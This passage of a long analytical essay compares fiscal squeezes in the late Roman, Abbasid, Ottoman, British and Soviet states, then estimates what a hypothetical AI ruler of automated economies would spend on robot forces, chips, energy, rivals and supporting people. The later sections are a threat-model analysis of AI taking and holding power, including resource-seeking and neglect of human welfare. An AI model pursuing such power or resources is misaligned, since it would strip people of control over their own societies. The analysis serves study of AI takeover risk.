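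The historian Peter Heather made the best-known estimate of what the army lost. In a treaty of 442, Valentinian let the Vandals keep the richest African provinces and got back some poorer ones, which were so badly damaged that he cut their taxes by seven-eighths. Heather calculated that this tax cut alone equalled the cost of about 18,000 infantrymen, and that the revenue lost from all of North Africa would have paid for nearly 40,000, or about 240,000 solidi a year at roughly 6 solidi a man. A list of army units from the 420s suggests that the western field army had around 110,000 men on paper, so the lost taxes could have paid for more than a third of it. The estimate is rough because it applies figures from the poorer provinces to the richer ones. It also depends on the type of soldier, since the same money would have paid for only a little over 20,000 cavalrymen.

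Some unpaid soldiers stopped serving. A biography of Saint Severinus, written in 511, describes how the garrisons on the upper Danube broke up when their pay ended. The unit at Passau held out longer and sent a few men to Italy to fetch its last wages. Raiders killed them on the way, and their comrades learned of it when the bodies washed up on the riverbank.

Other armed groups did not need wages from Italy. The government had settled the Visigoths in south-western Gaul in 418 in return for military service, and their kings later supported their own armies with local land and revenue. The Burgundians and Vandals had similar kingdoms. In 476 the soldiers in Italy demanded land as well. When the commander Orestes refused, they made Odoacer, one of their officers, king, and he deposed Orestes's son Romulus, the last emperor in Italy.

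Lack of money explains the later losses better than the first one. The Vandals took Africa by force, five years before the admission of 444. But without African taxes the western emperors could not afford to recover Africa or to replace the troops they needed elsewhere. The eastern emperors, who still had Egypt's revenue, paid for most of the large fleet that attacked the Vandals in 468. The attack failed disastrously, but the eastern empire survived. Since the two halves had similar laws, coins and armies, this suggests that keeping the richest provinces mattered a great deal. The East also had a strongly fortified capital and fewer exposed frontiers, however.

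### The caliph's unpaid guards

The Abbasid caliphs had a different problem, having created an army whose soldiers could not survive without wages. After a civil war in the early ninth century, they recruited soldiers mainly from Turks and other peoples on the north-eastern edges of the empire. Hugh Kennedy (2019), in *The Decline and Fall of the First Muslim Empire*, points out that these men had no land or relatives in the provinces they served. They could not accept lower pay or dismissal, so even a brief shortage could become a political crisis.

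In 861 some Turkish soldiers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Troops mutinied over pay two years later, and after another civil war military salaries cost twice as much each year as the land tax from the whole realm brought in, according to the historian al-Tabari. By then many provinces had stopped sending money, so the ratio partly reflects earlier losses of territory. In 867 a commander named Wasif told his men to "eat dirt" because he had no money to give them, and they killed him. In 869 soldiers killed the caliph al-Mu'tazz, who could not find 50,000 dinars for them. That was 1.1 million dirhams at the exchange rate used in an older revenue list, or less than 1 percent of the 164 million that southern Iraq was once supposed to yield in a year.

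Al-Mu'tazz had asked his wealthy mother for the money, but she refused. Hugh Kennedy takes his death as the clearest sign that the caliphs badly needed a way to borrow. Private lenders existed, but none could lend on the scale of an imperial budget. Philip II of Spain, by contrast, could have borrowed 50,000 dinars in an afternoon. In an emergency, the caliph's government arrested rich officials and tortured them until they handed over money they might or might not have stolen. This usually raised less than the government hoped.

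The caliphate survived this crisis for a time. From 870 the government reduced the army and balanced its budget, and two later caliphs are said to have run small surpluses, but by then they ruled a much smaller territory. Ahmad ibn Tulun, sent to govern Egypt in 868, had used its revenue to build an army and become effectively independent.

The caliphs now depended even more on southern Iraq, which in the older list had yielded about four times as much as Egypt and nearly five times as much as Syria. Its farms relied on irrigation canals that needed constant investment and protection from fighting. Between the middle of the ninth century and 915, recorded yields from many Iraqi districts fell by 85 to 97 percent. Wars and neglected canals probably caused most of the decline, although part of it may reflect differences in what the two lists counted. *State, Land Tax and Agriculture in Iraq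 from the Arab Conquest* (Campopiano, 2012) describes a decline in tax revenue that began centuries earlier and continued until 945, so the weak caliphs and corrupt officials whom contemporaries blamed cannot be the whole explanation.

The last stage began when commanders took over tax collection. In 927 an officer from Baghdad named Yaqut seized the province of Fars, in south-western Iran, and kept its revenue for his own troops. They were numerous and undisciplined, and his heavy taxes turned the landowners against him. One landowner offered another soldier, Ali ibn Buya, 200,000 dinars to bring his men to Fars. In 934 Ali defeated Yaqut and promised the caliph 4 million dirhams, less than a quarter of what Fars had once sent to Baghdad, in return for formal recognition. He never paid, and the caliph had no army that could make him.

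Ali's brother occupied Baghdad in 945. Short of cash himself, he gave his soldiers the right to collect taxes from particular estates in Iraq, an arrangement called iqta. The treasury no longer had to pay their wages, but it lost the revenue that could have covered them. The caliphs remained as religious figureheads.

A shortage of money explains the collapse in Iraq and Fars much better than it explains the earlier separation of more distant provinces. Spain had broken away in 756, when the caliphs were not short of money, and Yemen had never been fully under their control. For the distant provinces, Hugh Kennedy gives more weight to conversion to Islam. Once local leaders were Muslims, they could rule as good Muslims without belonging to the caliph's court. The Samanids, for example, governed north-eastern Iran independently while accepting robes and banners from Baghdad. Few of the new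 dynasties had to fight the caliph's troops for their independence.

### A mutiny in Istanbul

The Ottomans also came to rely on paid soldiers. Their older cavalry lived off timars, rights to collect taxes from one or more villages in return for service. As firearms spread, the sultans needed more infantry, whom they paid in cash. *Public finances* (Faroqhi, 2008) reports that the state's payroll grew from 41,000 to 91,000 people during the sixteenth century. In 1578 the sultan began a long and expensive war with Iran.

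The government responded in 1585 or 1586 by cutting the silver in the akçe, its main silver coin, by 44 percent and raising the official price of a gold florin from 60 akçes to 120. Kafadar (2018), in *Prelude to Ottoman Decline Consciousness*, explains that the saving was large because the standing army took more than half of all state spending. A soldier's salary that had been worth ten gold pieces was now worth five.

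*In the Absence of Domestic Currency* (Pamuk 1997) treats the soldiers' revolt of 1589 as a direct response to this pay cut. But Kafadar notes that the soldiers had accepted the officially debased coins for more than three years, and rebelled only after the coinage had deteriorated further and shopkeepers had begun refusing it. This timing suggests that soldiers may tolerate a large cut in the silver content of their coins as long as they can still spend their wages. The governor they killed had raised about 100 million akçes through a hated special tax to repair the coinage.

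Historians disagree about whether the later akçes contained more copper or were only lighter. Contemporary writers complained of "red" akçes, which suggests added copper, and Pamuk also believes the mints added it. Pfeiffer-Tas and Schindel (2013) tested coins from a hoard buried in the early seventeenth century and found that they had become lighter but no less pure, at least until the 1610s. Savers tend to hoard their best coins, so the worst ones may be missing from the hoard.

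The shortage of money lasted long after the revolt. The central treasury usually ran a surplus before the late sixteenth century but ran a deficit in nearly every year of the seventeenth, according to *The transformation of the Ottoman fiscal regime* (Ursinus, 2012). The janissaries, the sultan's infantry in Istanbul, helped to depose three sultans between 1618 and 1623. The government tried to restore the akçe in 1600, 1618, 1624 and 1640, and each of the last three attempts followed the accession of a new sultan who wanted the soldiers' goodwill. In the 1640s most of the mints closed for lack of silver, and people used European coins instead.

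Yet the empire did not break up. The janissaries lived in the capital and wanted a sultan who would pay them properly, so their revolts changed the ruler but the provinces stayed in the empire. In Anatolia, large bands of former soldiers and peasants, known as Celalis, rebelled from the 1590s. Many of their leaders wanted government posts rather than states of their own. In 1603, the sultan ended one rebellion by making its leader, Deli Hasan, governor of Bosnia.

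Pamuk estimates that the Ottoman provinces kept about as much revenue as the central budget contained. But much of this money supported thousands of individual cavalrymen, each with a small revenue grant (timar) that the sultan could take away, so no single governor could easily use it to pay a private army.

As the old cavalry became less useful, the Ottoman government sold the right to collect more of its taxes to tax farmers, who paid in advance. From 1695 it also sold such rights for life, and Ursinus thinks this helped to balance the budget as long as the empire avoided major wars. The buyers had a reason to protect the government that guaranteed their investment. Palomar College's *Ottoman Crisis and Adaptation, 1566-1768* credits a flexible government with getting the empire through these crises, and rejects the older idea of an unbroken decline until 1922.

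Karaman and Pamuk find in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective* that tax farming left a large share of the revenue with intermediaries, and that by the eighteenth century some provincial notables had become rich enough to keep troops. The clearest break came in Egypt, where Muhammad Ali became governor in 1805. He abolished the tax farms, took the revenue himself and built a conscript army that defeated the sultan's in 1832. In 1841 the sultan granted his family hereditary rule. The Ottomans had kept Egypt through their worst seventeenth-century deficits, but they lost effective control of it to a governor who could raise his own taxes and troops.

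### Britain's retreat

Britain ended the Second World War with a public debt of about two and a half times its GDP. It also owed more than £3 billion in sterling balances, money that other countries and colonies had earned during the war and held in London. India, the largest colony, had become one of Britain's main creditors, with a balance of over £1 billion, because Britain had agreed to pay for Indian troops who fought abroad.

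In August 1945 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned the British cabinet of a "financial Dunkirk" unless the United States helped. The United States lent $3.75 billion on condition that Britain let foreigners convert newly earned pounds into dollars. Convertibility began in July 1947, but so many holders sold their pounds that the government suspended it after five weeks. In 1949 Britain devalued the pound by 30 percent against the dollar.

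Britain kept paying its soldiers. Taxpayers at home bore much of the cost, and inflation reduced the value of lenders' bonds. India and other holders of sterling balances could spend them only gradually, and the devaluation reduced what they would buy in dollars. The most notable military unrest came in February 1946, when about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied over food, pay and racist treatment. The mutiny lasted only a few days, but it made British officials doubt that they could rely on Indian forces to hold the country.

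Within a month early in 1947, the British government announced that it would leave India, referred Palestine to the United Nations and told Washington that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey. All three decisions saved money. India would probably have become independent soon even if Britain had been rich, since its nationalist movement had enormous support and London had promised self-government during the war. But Britain's debts made independence much harder to delay.

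Finance also influenced which colonies Britain kept. Malaya's rubber and tin earned more dollars than the exports of any other colony, and from 1948 Britain fought a long war there against communist guerrillas. In the mid-1950s Britain still spent 7 or 8 percent of GDP on defence. When British and French troops landed at Suez in November 1956, investors sold pounds, and the United States blocked financial help for Britain until it agreed to withdraw. Another devaluation in 1967 led the government to announce two months later that it would close its main bases in Malaysia, Singapore and the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971.

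Colonial governments had always collected most of their own taxes and paid their own police, and India had its own army. The new governments could take over offices that already worked, which made an orderly transfer possible. Independence was not always peaceful. The partition of India killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Britain fought a brutal war in Kenya in the 1950s. But the British state remained solvent, and its public debt fell to about half of GDP by the mid-1970s. Hugh Kennedy mentions a still gentler transition in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which gradually replaced officials sent from London with their own leaders, almost without dispute.

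### The republics keep their taxes

Nobody knows exactly how much the Soviet Union spent on defence. The published budget for 1988 put defence spending at 20 billion roubles, or a little over 2 percent of national output. In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that it was 77 billion, or about 8 percent. The CIA's usual estimate was 15 to 17 percent, and some critics thought the true share was 25 percent or more. The estimates differ because Soviet planners set low prices for weapons and hid military research in civilian budgets.

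Even the CIA's figure is at least twice the American share at the time. It supports Paul Kennedy's view that the Soviet Union was overstretched, but it doesn't explain why the state collapsed in 1991. The burden had been heavy for decades, and military spending was already falling by 1989. Government revenue had changed more abruptly. World oil prices roughly halved in 1986, a campaign against alcohol reduced a major source of tax revenue, and reforms let state firms keep more of their profits and raise wages. By 1988 the budget deficit had reached around 9 percent of GDP.

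The central bank covered much of the gap with new money. It issued about 4 billion roubles of extra cash in 1985, 18 billion in 1989 and well over 100 billion in 1991. The government still controlled most prices, so at first the extra money emptied shops rather than raising prices. The state was earning seigniorage by issuing money instead of debasing coins, and people responded much as they had in Castile, by trading goods directly or holding foreign currency.

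The republics then began to withhold their taxes. The Soviet Union consisted of fifteen republics, each with its own government and budget, but the Communist Party had kept them obedient. In 1990 they held competitive elections, and their new leaders claimed control of local taxes and factories. That December, the parliament of Russia, by far the largest republic, voted to cut Russia's payments to the union budget by more than four-fifths. A compromise followed, but in the first three months of 1991 the union government received less than half the revenue it had planned for. Its deficit for those months exceeded the target for the whole year.

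Several republics withheld soldiers too. In the spring draft of 1990, Armenia supplied less than a tenth of its quota, and Georgia and Lithuania about a third or less. In August 1991 hardline officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but some of the troops they sent refused to attack the Russian parliament. Pay does not seem to have been the reason. Afterwards Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, took over one union ministry after another.

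By late November the Soviet government had no money left for its employees, and Yeltsin agreed that Russia would pay them. On 1 December more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Gorbachev and Yeltsin asked senior commanders for support within a day of each other. Yeltsin could offer higher pay, and the commanders backed him.

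Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, before the worst of the tax revolt, so lack of money was not the first cause of the Soviet breakup. The Central Asian republics became independent because the centre had collapsed. Hugh Kennedy finds little evidence that their leaders or people wanted independence, and in March 1991 more than nine-tenths of voters there supported keeping a reformed union.

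The union government was unusually vulnerable to losing revenue because it had no territory of its own to tax. The Abbasid caliphs still had Iraq after losing many provinces, but all Soviet revenue came from the republics. When Russia stopped paying, the union lost its largest source of income, and it could hardly use the army to collect the money because most of the army was based in Russia.

### What drives states to debase their money?

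The causes of debasement are easier to study statistically than the causes of breakup, because the sample is much larger. The main test by Karaman and colleagues used 3,739 observations from between 1500 and 1910, each covering one state in one year. Their eleven states included England, Spain, Russia, Poland-Lithuania and the Ottoman Empire. The result was:

depreciation = state average − 3.30L + 0.0431T − 0.0002T² + 0.71W + 0.78C

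A statistical model relates the percentage of silver or gold value that a currency lost in a year to legal and political limits on the ruler, tax revenue per head adjusted for prices, and the average numbers of foreign and civil wars over the previous three years. A state fighting one more war than usual lost an extra 0.7 percent of its currency's value a year, which is large compared with the average loss of 0.9 percent for the whole sample. Moving halfway up the 0 to 1 scale of limits on rulers reduced the yearly loss by about 1.65 percentage points.

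Karaman and colleagues find that states of middling fiscal capacity debased most, but their two tax terms put the peak at a higher tax level than "middling" suggests. The terms produce a curve that rises and then falls, with its peak at 0.0431 / (2 × 0.0002), or a T of about 108. The average state had a T of 37, and the highest value was 163. The rounded coefficients make the peak uncertain, but it is probably at least twice the average. Over most of the range, then, states that collected more tax also debased more, and debasement fell with further tax only among the strongest fiscal states. A separate test suggests that this is partly because capable states could get people to use copper or paper money, which they could then issue in excess.

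Karaman and colleagues also tested four explanations that do not depend on a ruler's need for money: worn and clipped coins, changes in the relative price of gold and silver, debasement by neighbours, and a shortage of precious metal. None had a statistically significant effect overall, though each may have mattered in particular places. Chilosi and Volckart reached similar conclusions for the late Middle Ages, finding that war made the debasement of silver more likely and that princes debased it more often than city-states did.

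These results are strong evidence that rulers debased because they needed money for war and nobody could stop them. They are much weaker evidence about breakup, because the study measures what happened to the currency and drops a state from the sample once it disappears. Poland-Lithuania, like the Dutch Republic, had a relatively stable currency but did not survive. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the whole country between 1772 and 1795. Its mints had worked so irregularly that it had little chance to debase its coins, and it issued its only paper money in 1794.

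### Who collects the taxes and pays the troops?

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Size of the squeeze | Who went unpaid | Who controlled provincial revenue | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Rome, 439–476 | Lost taxes worth perhaps 40,000 infantrymen | Frontier garrisons | Kings with their own armies | Separate kingdoms |
| Abbasid caliphate, 861–945 | Army pay at one point twice the land tax | Soldiers in the capital | Governors and commanders | Separate dynasties |
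| Ottoman Empire, 1585–1690s | Deficits in most years | Soldiers received bad coins | Thousands of cavalrymen, and tax farmers | Revolts and reform |
| Britain, 1945–1971 | Debt of 2.5 times GDP; repeated runs on the pound | No large group of soldiers; lenders lost value | Colonial governments | Mostly planned withdrawal |
| Soviet Union, 1990–1991 | Less than half of planned revenue in early 1991 | Union employees, until Russia paid them | Republic governments | Fifteen states |

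In all three breakups, someone outside the capital could collect revenue and pay armed men with it. Rome in 260 fits too, since Postumus had the army of the Rhine and the taxes of Gaul. The Ottoman case suggests that money kept in the provinces breaks up an empire only if one person or government controls enough of it to support an army. Muhammad Ali controlled that much in Egypt, but a cavalryman with a few villages did not.

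This condition cannot be sufficient. Spain's American treasuries met it for centuries before the empire broke up, and the Soviet republics had their own budgets long before 1990. In both cases the local authorities obeyed the centre for other reasons, until Napoleon removed the Spanish king and competitive elections gave the republics' leaders voters of their own. A shortage of money makes obedience less attractive, because the centre demands more and has less to offer or threaten with, but local leaders also need a following to break away.

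The location of the unpaid soldiers also matters. Troops in the capital can replace the ruler, and they have little reason to divide the empire that pays them. The janissaries killed officials and deposed sultans without trying to found a state. The caliph's guards did the same, but the nine years of disorder after 861 gave governors like Ibn Tulun time to become independent. A mutiny in the capital can therefore break up an empire if provincial rulers already have armies and the mutiny lasts long enough.

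Reform requires time and a source of money that survives the first crisis. The Ottomans still held the Balkans and Anatolia and could sell future taxes for cash. Britain had American loans and a rich economy at home. The caliphs balanced their budget for a generation after 870, but the farmland that paid for the recovery was failing. Western Rome had neither lenders nor a safe tax base after 439.

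A ruler can also choose not to fight. Britain faced colonies that could govern themselves, and it usually handed over power before the colonies took it. Gorbachev allowed some violence in the Baltic republics in January 1991 but would not order a full-scale war to save the union. Hugh Kennedy thinks that a Moscow government determined to keep Eastern Europe could have delayed the region's freedom, though perhaps with much bloodshed. Whether an empire retreats or breaks up therefore depends partly on what its rulers are willing to do, not only on what they can afford.

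These five cases can suggest this pattern but cannot prove it, because they were chosen for their different endings, and a historian who knows the ending can easily find a condition that fits. A fair test would cover every large empire with a lasting deficit and record who controlled provincial taxes and troops before any province left.

In at least two of the cases, the centre lost the revenue before it lost the territory. Yaqut took the revenue of Fars seven years before Ali ibn Buya established a separate dynasty there, and Russia's parliament cut its payments to the centre a year before the Soviet Union ended.

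## What would an AI ruler with automated production still have to pay for?

When the western Roman Empire, the caliphate and the Soviet Union broke up, someone outside the capital could collect revenue and use it to pay armed men. A hypothetical AI ruler would have no soldiers or workers to pay if machines produced its goods, guarded its territory and repaired one another, assuming for now that the machines obeyed. But they would still use up energy, materials and spare parts, so the ruler could face shortages even if it owed no money.

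### The military bill without wages

The yearly cost of holding territory is roughly:

N × (w + u)

N is the number of units of force, such as soldiers or guard robots. w is each unit's pay and benefits, and u is everything else the unit uses up in a year, including equipment, energy, transport and replacements for whatever breaks. Automation removes w. It also changes u, because a robot needs electricity and chips instead of a soldier's boots and rifle.

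How much an AI ruler saves by eliminating military pay depends on pay's share of military spending. If a ruler spends 30 percent of revenue on the military and 70 percent of that is pay, eliminating pay leaves a cost of 9 percent of revenue. If pay is only 25 percent of military spending, the remaining cost is 22.5 percent of revenue.

Rome was probably closer to the first case. The army took 70 to 75 percent of imperial spending, but nobody knows how much of that was pay, which also had to cover the soldiers' food and equipment. If pay made up 80 to 90 percent of the army's cost, which is a guess, an army without pay would have cost 7 to 15 percent of the old budget.

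The United States is closer to the second case. The Congressional Budget Office's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request* (2026) puts service members' pay and benefits at $195 billion out of $961 billion. Civilian staff and contractors paid from operating accounts bring the total to $340 billion, and the military health system adds about $45 billion. In the 2027 request, described in the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), service members account for $205 billion out of $1.45 trillion, and more than half of the money would go to buying and developing weapons.

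The table applies these shares to the same imaginary ruler, who spends 30 percent of revenue on force. The real American percentage is lower.

| Case | Pay as a share of the military bill | Share of revenue still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration, mostly pay | 70% | 9.0% |
| Illustration, mostly equipment | 25% | 22.5% |
| US 2026 request, service members only | 20% | 23.9% |
| US 2026 request, with civilians and contractors | 35% | 19.4% |
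| US 2026 request, with health care too | 40% | 18.0% |
| US 2027 request, service members only | 14% | 25.8% |

These shares understate what people cost a modern army. The 2027 request also includes $21.5 billion to deal with poor barracks and $12.2 billion for child care, shops, schools and other services for military families. Veterans' benefits come mostly from another department's budget. CBO's *Defense and National Security* puts all military compensation, including those benefits, at $600 billion in the 2025 request. That is 162 percent more than in 1980 after inflation, although the active-duty force shrank by about a third. A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would still have to pay most of the veterans' share for decades, unless it defaulted.

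Wages are also part of the price of equipment. When the Pentagon buys a submarine, much of the money ends up with welders, engineers and steelworkers. An AI ruler whose factories and mines needed no workers would save those wages too. Its remaining costs would be for what the machines consumed, and could be well below 18 percent of revenue.

### Expensive ships and cheap drones

Weapons have tended to become more expensive. In the early 1980s the aerospace executive Norman Augustine plotted the price of American combat aircraft and joked that by 2054 the whole defence budget would buy one plane. Ships follow a similar pattern. Part of a $5.7 billion supplement to the 2025 budget paid for cost increases on a single class of submarine, and CBO estimates that the navy's 2025 plan for a fleet of 390 ships would cost about $40 billion a year until 2054. Automation would remove some of this cost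 growth. CBO expects wages, services and materials to push up defence costs faster than general inflation after 2026, and of these only materials would clearly remain an expense. But weapons also become more expensive because each side tries to outdo the other's latest model, and automating production would not change that.

Cheap drones have had the opposite effect. In Ukraine, both armies have destroyed tanks worth millions of dollars with drones that cost a few hundred. Russia's larger attack drones cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars each, while a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs about $4 million. An AI ruler and its enemies could both buy such drones, but the ruler would have more to defend. The CBO estimated in 2026 that protecting a typical military base against small drones would cost about $74 million, plus at least $5 million a year. Protecting 1,000 power stations,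 data centres and ports to the same standard would cost an AI ruler about $74 billion, plus at least $5 billion a year. A rebel could choose the least protected site and attack it with a drone costing perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

Robots themselves may be fairly cheap. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, compares humanoid robots to cars, with prices in the tens of thousands of dollars once factories make enough of them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour.

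The American military spends about $94,000 a year on pay and benefits for each member, counting part-time reservists as whole members. If a $30,000 garrison robot lasted three years in a quiet province, replacing it would cost $10,000 a year. If enemies destroyed each robot after four months in a war, the cost would rise to $90,000 a year before electricity and repairs, eliminating most of the saving.

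### What AI costs now

The machines' intelligence also costs money, at present an enormous amount. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds up the capital spending that five American companies plan for 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
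| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Up to $88 billion |
| Total | Up to $828 billion |

The total is approaching the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. In the third quarter, every company on the list except Microsoft, including Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, had negative free cash flow. They spent more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in.

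The companies have also committed to much more spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone has promised over $1 trillion for data centres, leases and energy. A Morgan Stanley analysis of a slightly different group of seven companies also found about $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) adds that the same companies have an estimated $770 billion in debts and leases on their balance sheets. Oracle has gone furthest: according to The Next Web (2026), its capital spending reached 174 percent of its operating cash flow in its latest fiscal year, up from 47 percent four years earlier, and its credit rating is one notch above junk.

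The builders of AI therefore depend on patient lenders, much as Philip II did, although the builders are borrowing to buy assets that they expect to be profitable. An AI ruler that emerged from this industry would at first depend on the same lenders, or on whoever had taken over the data centres.

But these figures are a poor estimate of what an established AI ruler would cost to run, because most of the spending is for expansion and most of the computing serves paying customers. Upkeep is a better measure. If an AI ruler needed $2 trillion worth of chips and replaced them every five years, it would spend $400 billion a year, which is large compared with today's military budgets but only about a third of one percent of world output. Binder notes that the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls rapidly from year to year. A ruler could take advantage of this if older chips were good enough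 for its purposes. If it had to match a rival's newest systems, it might need to replace chips long before they wore out.

### The case for escape

Growth offers the most hopeful way out of a fiscal squeeze, because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of revenue as revenue rises. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. He finds that physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

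Growth would be so fast because nearly all output could go into making more machines. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would be of little use without more workers. If robots can build more robots, the supply of workers no longer limits growth. Binder assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human work.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, also expect the first doubling of an automated robot workforce to take about a year. They think growth would then accelerate, because robots get cheaper to make with experience. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Eventually the number might double in days or weeks, an estimate based partly on fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. They describe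 the paper as a rough research note.

If the cost of force grows by h a year and output by g, the share of output that the ruler spends on force after t years is:

starting share × ((1 + h) / (1 + g))^t

Suppose the ruler starts by spending 22.5 percent of output on force, and output doubles every year. If the cost of force stays the same, its share of output falls to 0.7 percent after five years. If the cost grows by 50 percent a year, the share falls to 5.3 percent. If the cost also doubles every year, the share stays at 22.5 percent. The argument that growth would free the ruler from this burden depends as much on how fast the cost of force rises as on how fast output rises, but the growth forecasts cover only output.

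All these growth rates are conjecture, because no economy has ever run without workers, and Binder's tables, though real, describe factories designed around people. Some economists expect far less growth. In 2024 the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects, fairly, that this effectively freezes AI at its 2023 abilities, which are already badly out of date. The fast rates would also take time to reach. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity supply about four, because today's economy makes few robots and the machine tools for building more are scarce. More people might work in factories during this boom, so a new AI ruler could have a large payroll for its first few years.

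### Energy, materials and distance

Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could rise 1,000 to 10,000 times. An automated economy that doubled every year with no gain in energy efficiency would reach that ceiling in 10 to 13 years.

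A ceiling that high would not by itself bring back the fiscal squeeze. If the cost of force had stayed fixed while the economy grew to that limit, it would be a tiny fraction of one percent of output. But if it had grown as fast as the economy, it would still take the same share of output, and further growth could no longer reduce that share.

Raw materials look like an even weaker limit on total output. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so its costs could rise a great deal without slowing growth much. But a shortage of one material can do harm out of proportion to its price. The Pentagon wants $48.8 billion in 2027 to secure minerals, including those used in magnets and batteries, partly because it fears that other countries could cut off supplies. An AI ruler could have the same problem with a province that held its best mines or its only advanced chip factory. Western Rome never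 recovered from losing Africa's taxes, and losing chipmaking machines might be worse, because a ruler could not replace them by raising taxes elsewhere.

Using force far away would also still cost more, as Kenneth Boulding argued of human armies, because robots need spare parts and electricity wherever they go. A ruler could avoid much of this expense by building robot factories in every province. But each province would then have its own source of military force, as the Rhine had under Postumus, which could make a breakup easier.

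### Ambitions that grow with income

Rulers with more money have often fought more, as the resource-curse argument about Spanish silver suggests. Between 1566–1574 and 1585–1596, Philip II's average revenue rose by 86 percent and his military spending by 104 percent. The Pentagon's 2027 request is 44 percent higher than its 2026 budget, although no enemy's strength has grown that much in a year.

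An AI ruler might behave differently, since nobody knows what its goals would be. If it wanted only to keep a fixed territory quiet, it could spend a smaller share of output on force each year. If it wanted as many resources as possible, it would keep finding new places to hold, and h would stay close to g. Some writers on AI risk, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expect advanced systems to seek resources whatever their final goals are, because resources help with almost any goal. This argument is theoretical, and evidence from today's systems cannot settle it.

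### A ruler with rivals

Rivals would automate as well. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, includes his argument that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back, since the others would soon outproduce it. The military effect is easy to see in an example. Suppose an AI ruler has four times its rival's output, which by Binder's estimate is what a two-year head start would give it. The rival spends 20 percent of its output on force, and the ruler wants to have twice as much force. It must spend:

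2 × 20% / 4 = 10%

If both economies double every year, this figure is still 10 percent a decade later, when each economy is about a thousand times larger. Growth doesn't ease the ruler's budget in this case, because the force it needs grows with the rival's output.

Automation could even strengthen the drag on growth that Paul Kennedy expected from defence spending. The effect looks small in modern economies, but their supply of workers limits how much extra investment can achieve. In an automated economy, the machines used for defence could otherwise be building more machines.

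By Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested nearly everything would double about every 12 months, while one that reinvested half would double every 20 months. Suppose the AI ruler starts with a fourfold lead but spends half its output on force and on its subjects, while its rival reinvests everything. After five years, the ruler's economy has doubled three times and the rival's five times, so the two economies are the same size. In the earlier example with ordinary growth rates, a leading power took 36 years to lose a twofold lead.

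A rival that spends nothing on defence may not survive for five years beside a power four times its size. The leader would have a strong reason to attack while its advantage lasted. Davidson and Hadshar warn that the country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage over everyone else. An AI ruler with rivals might therefore face either a permanent military burden or a short war to end the rivalry.

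### A ruler without rivals

An AI ruler might win such a war, or its economy might grow so fast that nobody could challenge it. Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the second possibility in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its production every year while other countries' output stayed constant, it would produce more than all the others combined within two years, and ten times as much within five. The others would probably grow too, so these times are lower limits.

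A ruler of the whole world would need force only against rebels, criminals and accidents. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants to control a hostile population. At that ratio, controlling 8 billion people would take 160 million robots. At $10,000 a year each, they would cost $1.6 trillion, or about 1.3 percent of today's world output of roughly $120 trillion. Governments now spend about 2.5 percent of world output on their armed forces. Even if electricity, repairs and computing doubled the cost of each robot, the ruler would spend about the same share as governments do now.

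This estimate requires cheap, reliable robots but not explosive growth. It may well be too low, because a rule of thumb for human soldiers may not fit machines, and rebels with drones could force the ruler to replace each robot more often than every three years. Still, the estimate could be far too low without changing the conclusion. Having no rivals would relieve the fiscal pressure on an AI ruler more than having no wages to pay.

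Supporting the population might be the larger expense. If machines did all the work, most people would have no wages, and a ruler that wanted them to stay alive would have to support them. Paying each person $5,000 a year would cost $40 trillion, which is 25 times the cost of the robots in the example and a third of today's world output. After two doublings of output, it would be about 8 percent. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would require at least three doublings, even if none of the new output went to force. A ruler indifferent to human welfare could avoid this expense by leaving people without the means to live.

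### Taxpayers, lenders and money

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine how a human government could raise money as AI takes over production. They argue that revenue from wage taxes would shrink first. Consumption taxes could make up for the loss as long as people still bought most of what the economy produced. If AI systems came to own the capital and used the output for their own purposes, consumption taxes would fail as well, and the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

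Their model of this last stage has a single AI entity that owns all the capital, K. Each unit of capital yields A units of resources a year, including what remains of the capital itself. The entity keeps some for its own goals and reinvests the rest, and the government takes a share τ of what would have been reinvested and gives it to people. Next year's capital is:

(1 − τ) × γ × A × K

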